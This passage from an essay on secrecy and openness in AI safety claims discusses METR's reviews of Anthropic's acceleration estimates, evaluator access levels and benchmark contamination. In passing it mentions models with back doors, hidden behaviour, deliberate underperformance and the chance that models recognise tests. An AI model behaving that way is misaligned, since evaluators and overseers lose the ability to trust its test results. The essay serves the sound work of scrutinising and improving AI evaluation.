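When x is 1.9, this comes to 1.72. AI's share would reach 2 only if the total reached 2.25, so the September claim may well have been true as worded. But few readers would have guessed from it that the overall pace had roughly doubled.

The same arithmetic weakens a complaint about the next card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that 32 of Anthropic's 100 recalculations gave a speedup of 2 or more, and concludes that the company could not confidently deny a doubling. If the 80 per cent figure is right, the relevant total is 2.25, near the top of the card's interval, but that figure is very uncertain.

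Anthropic has since accepted that it met the threshold, according to thezvi, who quotes the company's S-1 (the document a US company files before selling shares to the public). The policy applies when the company observes or expects a certain acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. METR had already judged, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

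METR's own estimate has serious limits. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't easily tell which analysis is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Like the Skipjack panel, METR could publish its conclusion but not all the evidence for it.

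### The argument from computer security

Hall and colleagues draw three lessons for AI developers and regulators from how computer security turned away from secret designs.

Engineers should state what a system does not protect against. No one can fully specify what it means for a large system to be secure, so security engineers write a threat model, which lists the attackers and conditions the system should withstand. Hall and colleagues think AI researchers pay too little attention to threats outside the threat model. They want a description complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether it is covered. A developer can usually provide this without revealing a trade secret. For the acceleration claim, the description would include a warning that the index mostly measures tasks with clear answers.

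Outsiders find flaws that insiders miss, provided that companies invite them and respond to their reports. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the research needed to find such flaws. Hall and colleagues see this as a repeat of the early hostility to security researchers. The comparison is fair, but permission alone would not ensure that flaws are found. The Heartbleed bug went unnoticed for about two years in code that anyone could inspect.

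Most users will never understand encryption well enough to judge it, yet they rely on it when they bank online. People may have even less choice about an AI system that the police or a welfare office uses. Customers seldom demand openness in such cases and companies gain little by offering it, so Hall and colleagues think regulation, certification or professional norms may be needed to ensure it.

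Their main example is anonymisation, which means removing names from data before publishing it. Companies and public bodies released supposedly anonymous census records and film-viewing histories. Critics had doubts early on, but most organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers identified people in the data. The attacks also encouraged work on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about one person. This is good evidence for publishing attacks, but also a warning about publishing other things, because nobody could take back the data.

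Hall and colleagues concede several differences between AI and ordinary security:

- A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private. Publishing the program without the data or the trained model explains little.
- It may be unclear whom to tell about a flaw. If a model repeats private records, the developer, the owner of the records and the people in them may all have conflicting interests.
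- Developers must trade privacy against performance in ways that are hard to measure, and a change that improves one can harm the other.
- Once people know which measure counts, they tend to optimise for it, and it stops being a good measure. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security.

One answer to the trade-secret objection is that security companies made the same objection for decades, and growing openness does not seem to have crippled their industry. This is reassuring about publishing test methods, but less so about publishing a whole model, since many companies that use public ciphers still keep the rest of their products private.

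### What evaluators can detect

A company can show evaluators details that it withholds from the public. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Each level specifies what evaluators can do with the model, what information they get about it and how long they have.

| Level | Access to the model | Main information | What evaluators could detect |
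|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Questions and answers, written reasoning, versions without refusal training | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform | Obvious dangerous abilities and jailbreaks |
| AL2 (grey-box) | AL1, plus further training on the evaluators' data and the probability of each word | AL1, plus detailed methods of the company's own tests | Abilities hidden by refusals or weak prompts, and subtler gaps in safeguards |
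| AL3 (white-box) | AL2, plus the model's internal activity and direct access to its filters | AL2, plus full test reports, filter thresholds and a breakdown of the training data | Back doors, hidden behaviour and deliberate underperformance |

Evaluators would have at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third.

Suppose that a model gives a certain four-word dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator at AL1 who asks 1,000 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). An evaluator at AL2 can look up the probability of each word given the words before it. If each probability is 0.1, the evaluator can calculate the answer's probability as 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, without repeated sampling. But this works only for an answer that the evaluator has thought to check.

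Giving evaluators more access creates risks for the company. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and structure, and evaluators who test the filters learn how to get around them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with temporary accounts, records of what evaluators do, and access through the company's own servers. They consider AL2 clearly within reach. AL3 is more speculative, because in January 2026 no outside evaluator appeared to have tried it on a closed commercial model.

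They also warn that one kind of access does not replace another. METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's data but, as Lorica notes, did not have unrestricted access to its unreleased models. METR was therefore better placed to judge the pace of progress than to find a back door in one of those models.

Outside evaluators have often had little time. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators may also have to rely on brief assurances from the company. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement is useful if the company is honest and careful, but it includes no evidence that the evaluator can check.

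### Who can demand access

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not define the word precisely. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum, because the Code accepts "best practice" as one standard and most leading developers already offer something like AL1. If best practice means what developers commonly do, they can keep the standard low by all offering little access. The Code's minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations is more useful, because anyone can tell whether a company has met it.

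In the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

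METR's study of acceleration began before this arrangement and is separate from it, according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The study therefore can't show how well embedded evaluators will work. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that in November most safety testing still took place inside the companies.

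Illinois legislators have taken up a bill, SB 315, that would require audits. One clear advantage of a legal duty over an invitation is that a developer cannot withdraw the duty after a bad review. But an audit law helps the public only if it specifies what the auditor may see and who can edit the findings. A badly written law might allow an audit in which the auditor has AL1 access and a company lawyer removes the figures from the findings.

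### Where the comparison with ciphers is weak

The case for publishing a design is weakest for a model's weights. Publishing a cipher does not reveal the key, but anyone who downloads a model's weights gets all of the model's abilities and can often remove its refusals with further training. If the developer later finds a dangerous ability, it cannot recall the copies. Kerckhoffs's principle gives a developer reason to plan for theft of the weights, but not to publish them.

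Some test results are dangerous to publish. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, and publishing all the evidence could mean publishing correct answers to questions about weapons. Hall and colleagues answer worries about misuse by citing encrypted messaging, which protects dissidents as well as criminals, but they admit the parallel is limited. A working method for making a pathogen has far fewer innocent users than encrypted messaging does.

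A company can still publish the scores without the answers. In the Mythos 5.2 card, as thezvi quotes it, Anthropic reported on teams that used the model to plan difficult biological work. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders thought that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These figures don't reveal how to do the work. thezvi complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much higher they would have had to be to cross the threshold.

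Cryptographers rarely have this problem, since a more efficient attack can disprove a claim like that of HAWK's designers. There is no such test for a statement that a risk is "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August improves on this by dividing its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so critics can see which step to dispute. It also lists limitations, including the chance that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. But words like "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" make it hard to agree on whether a claim has been refuted. METR could challenge the factor of 2 because it was unusually precise.

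Flaws in a model may also take a long time to repair. A developer can replace a filter in weeks, but bad behavior learned in training may require retraining and could come back. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that, for this reason, AI is more like biosecurity than computer security. If no repair is coming, coordinated disclosure could keep the flaw secret permanently. It seems better to announce the flaw without the working attack, as the hotel-lock researchers did.

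Finally, many failures involve no attacker. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the appropriate dose of a drug and may be harmed if the model gets it wrong. Hiding how the company tested for such errors doesn't hinder criminals, but it makes it harder for doctors and pharmacists to notice if the test left out a common medicine. The argument against secrecy is therefore stronger here than for locks.

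### Secret test questions

Testers have one good reason to hide part of a test even when there is no attacker. If the questions are public, developers may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score will no longer show how it handles new questions.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers used for years to compare models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. It had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. If a model can solve a share a of new problems, but has memorised the answers to a share e of the test, its expected score is

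a + e × (1 − a).

A model that can solve 60 per cent of new problems and has memorised a quarter of the test scores 70 per cent.

Test questions are much like a key, because their owner can replace them after a leak without inventing a new kind of test. The method of writing and marking them is more like a design, and outsiders should be able to examine it. For example, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Keeping the problems secret would have prevented models from memorising them, but it would also have made the faulty checks harder to find.

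Replacing test questions is harder than replacing a cipher key, because the new questions have to be about as difficult as the old ones. If they are easier, the next model will seem to have improved even if it hasn't. A tester can compare the difficulty of the two sets by giving both to the same older model.

A developer that writes its own secret test knows the questions and wants a good score, so an outside body would be a better holder. That body could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before the test and the questions themselves after retiring them, so that anyone could confirm that nobody had swapped them. This partly answers Hall and colleagues' worry about publishing measures, since the measure can be public while the current questions are not. A developer could still train its model to do well on that kind of question.

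### The developers' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic gives two general reasons for withholding information: some of it would help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It also justified its redactions to METR's report by saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up.

McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what drives the speedup would give others "a roadmap" and worsen the risks METR is worried about. Lockmakers had no equivalent of this argument. If fast progress is dangerous, keeping its methods secret protects the public as well as the company.

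The same redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares when METR's report came out. An outsider cannot tell why Anthropic made a particular deletion, though a reviewer who has seen both versions often can. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could not discuss.

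In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its review covered the redactions. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a later report, notes that Anthropic relied heavily on evidence it had not published and that METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate. METR (2026) still found in May that this later report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and poorly framed. METR's favourable reviews are more believable because it was able to publish this unfavourable one.

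The roadmap argument also doesn't cover everything that Anthropic withheld. Publishing the private remark in August that the speedup might plausibly exceed 2 would have shown the public how unsure the company was, without showing a rival how to go faster.

### Questions to ask about a claim

A reader can learn a good deal about a safety claim without seeing weights, recipes or current test questions. These questions are a start:

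- **What result would make the claim false?** If the developer can't name one, the claim is closer to an opinion than a finding.
- **How close was the result to the limit, and how uncertain is it?** "Less than 2" describes 1.2 as well as 1.97.
- **Would the test have found the problem?** A short bounty without a winner, or a week of black-box testing, may have had little chance of doing so.
- **Which version did the evaluators test?** METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Here the difference made the test stricter, but it could as easily go the other way.
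- **Which findings are the evaluators' own?** METR's summary for the Mythos 5.2 card includes results that it introduces with the words "Anthropic reports". Those are still the company's evidence.
- **What harm would come from publishing each missing item?** A reason for hiding a training method is not a reason for hiding a margin of error.
- **Has anyone outside compared the public version with the private one, and could they say so if the public version was misleading?**
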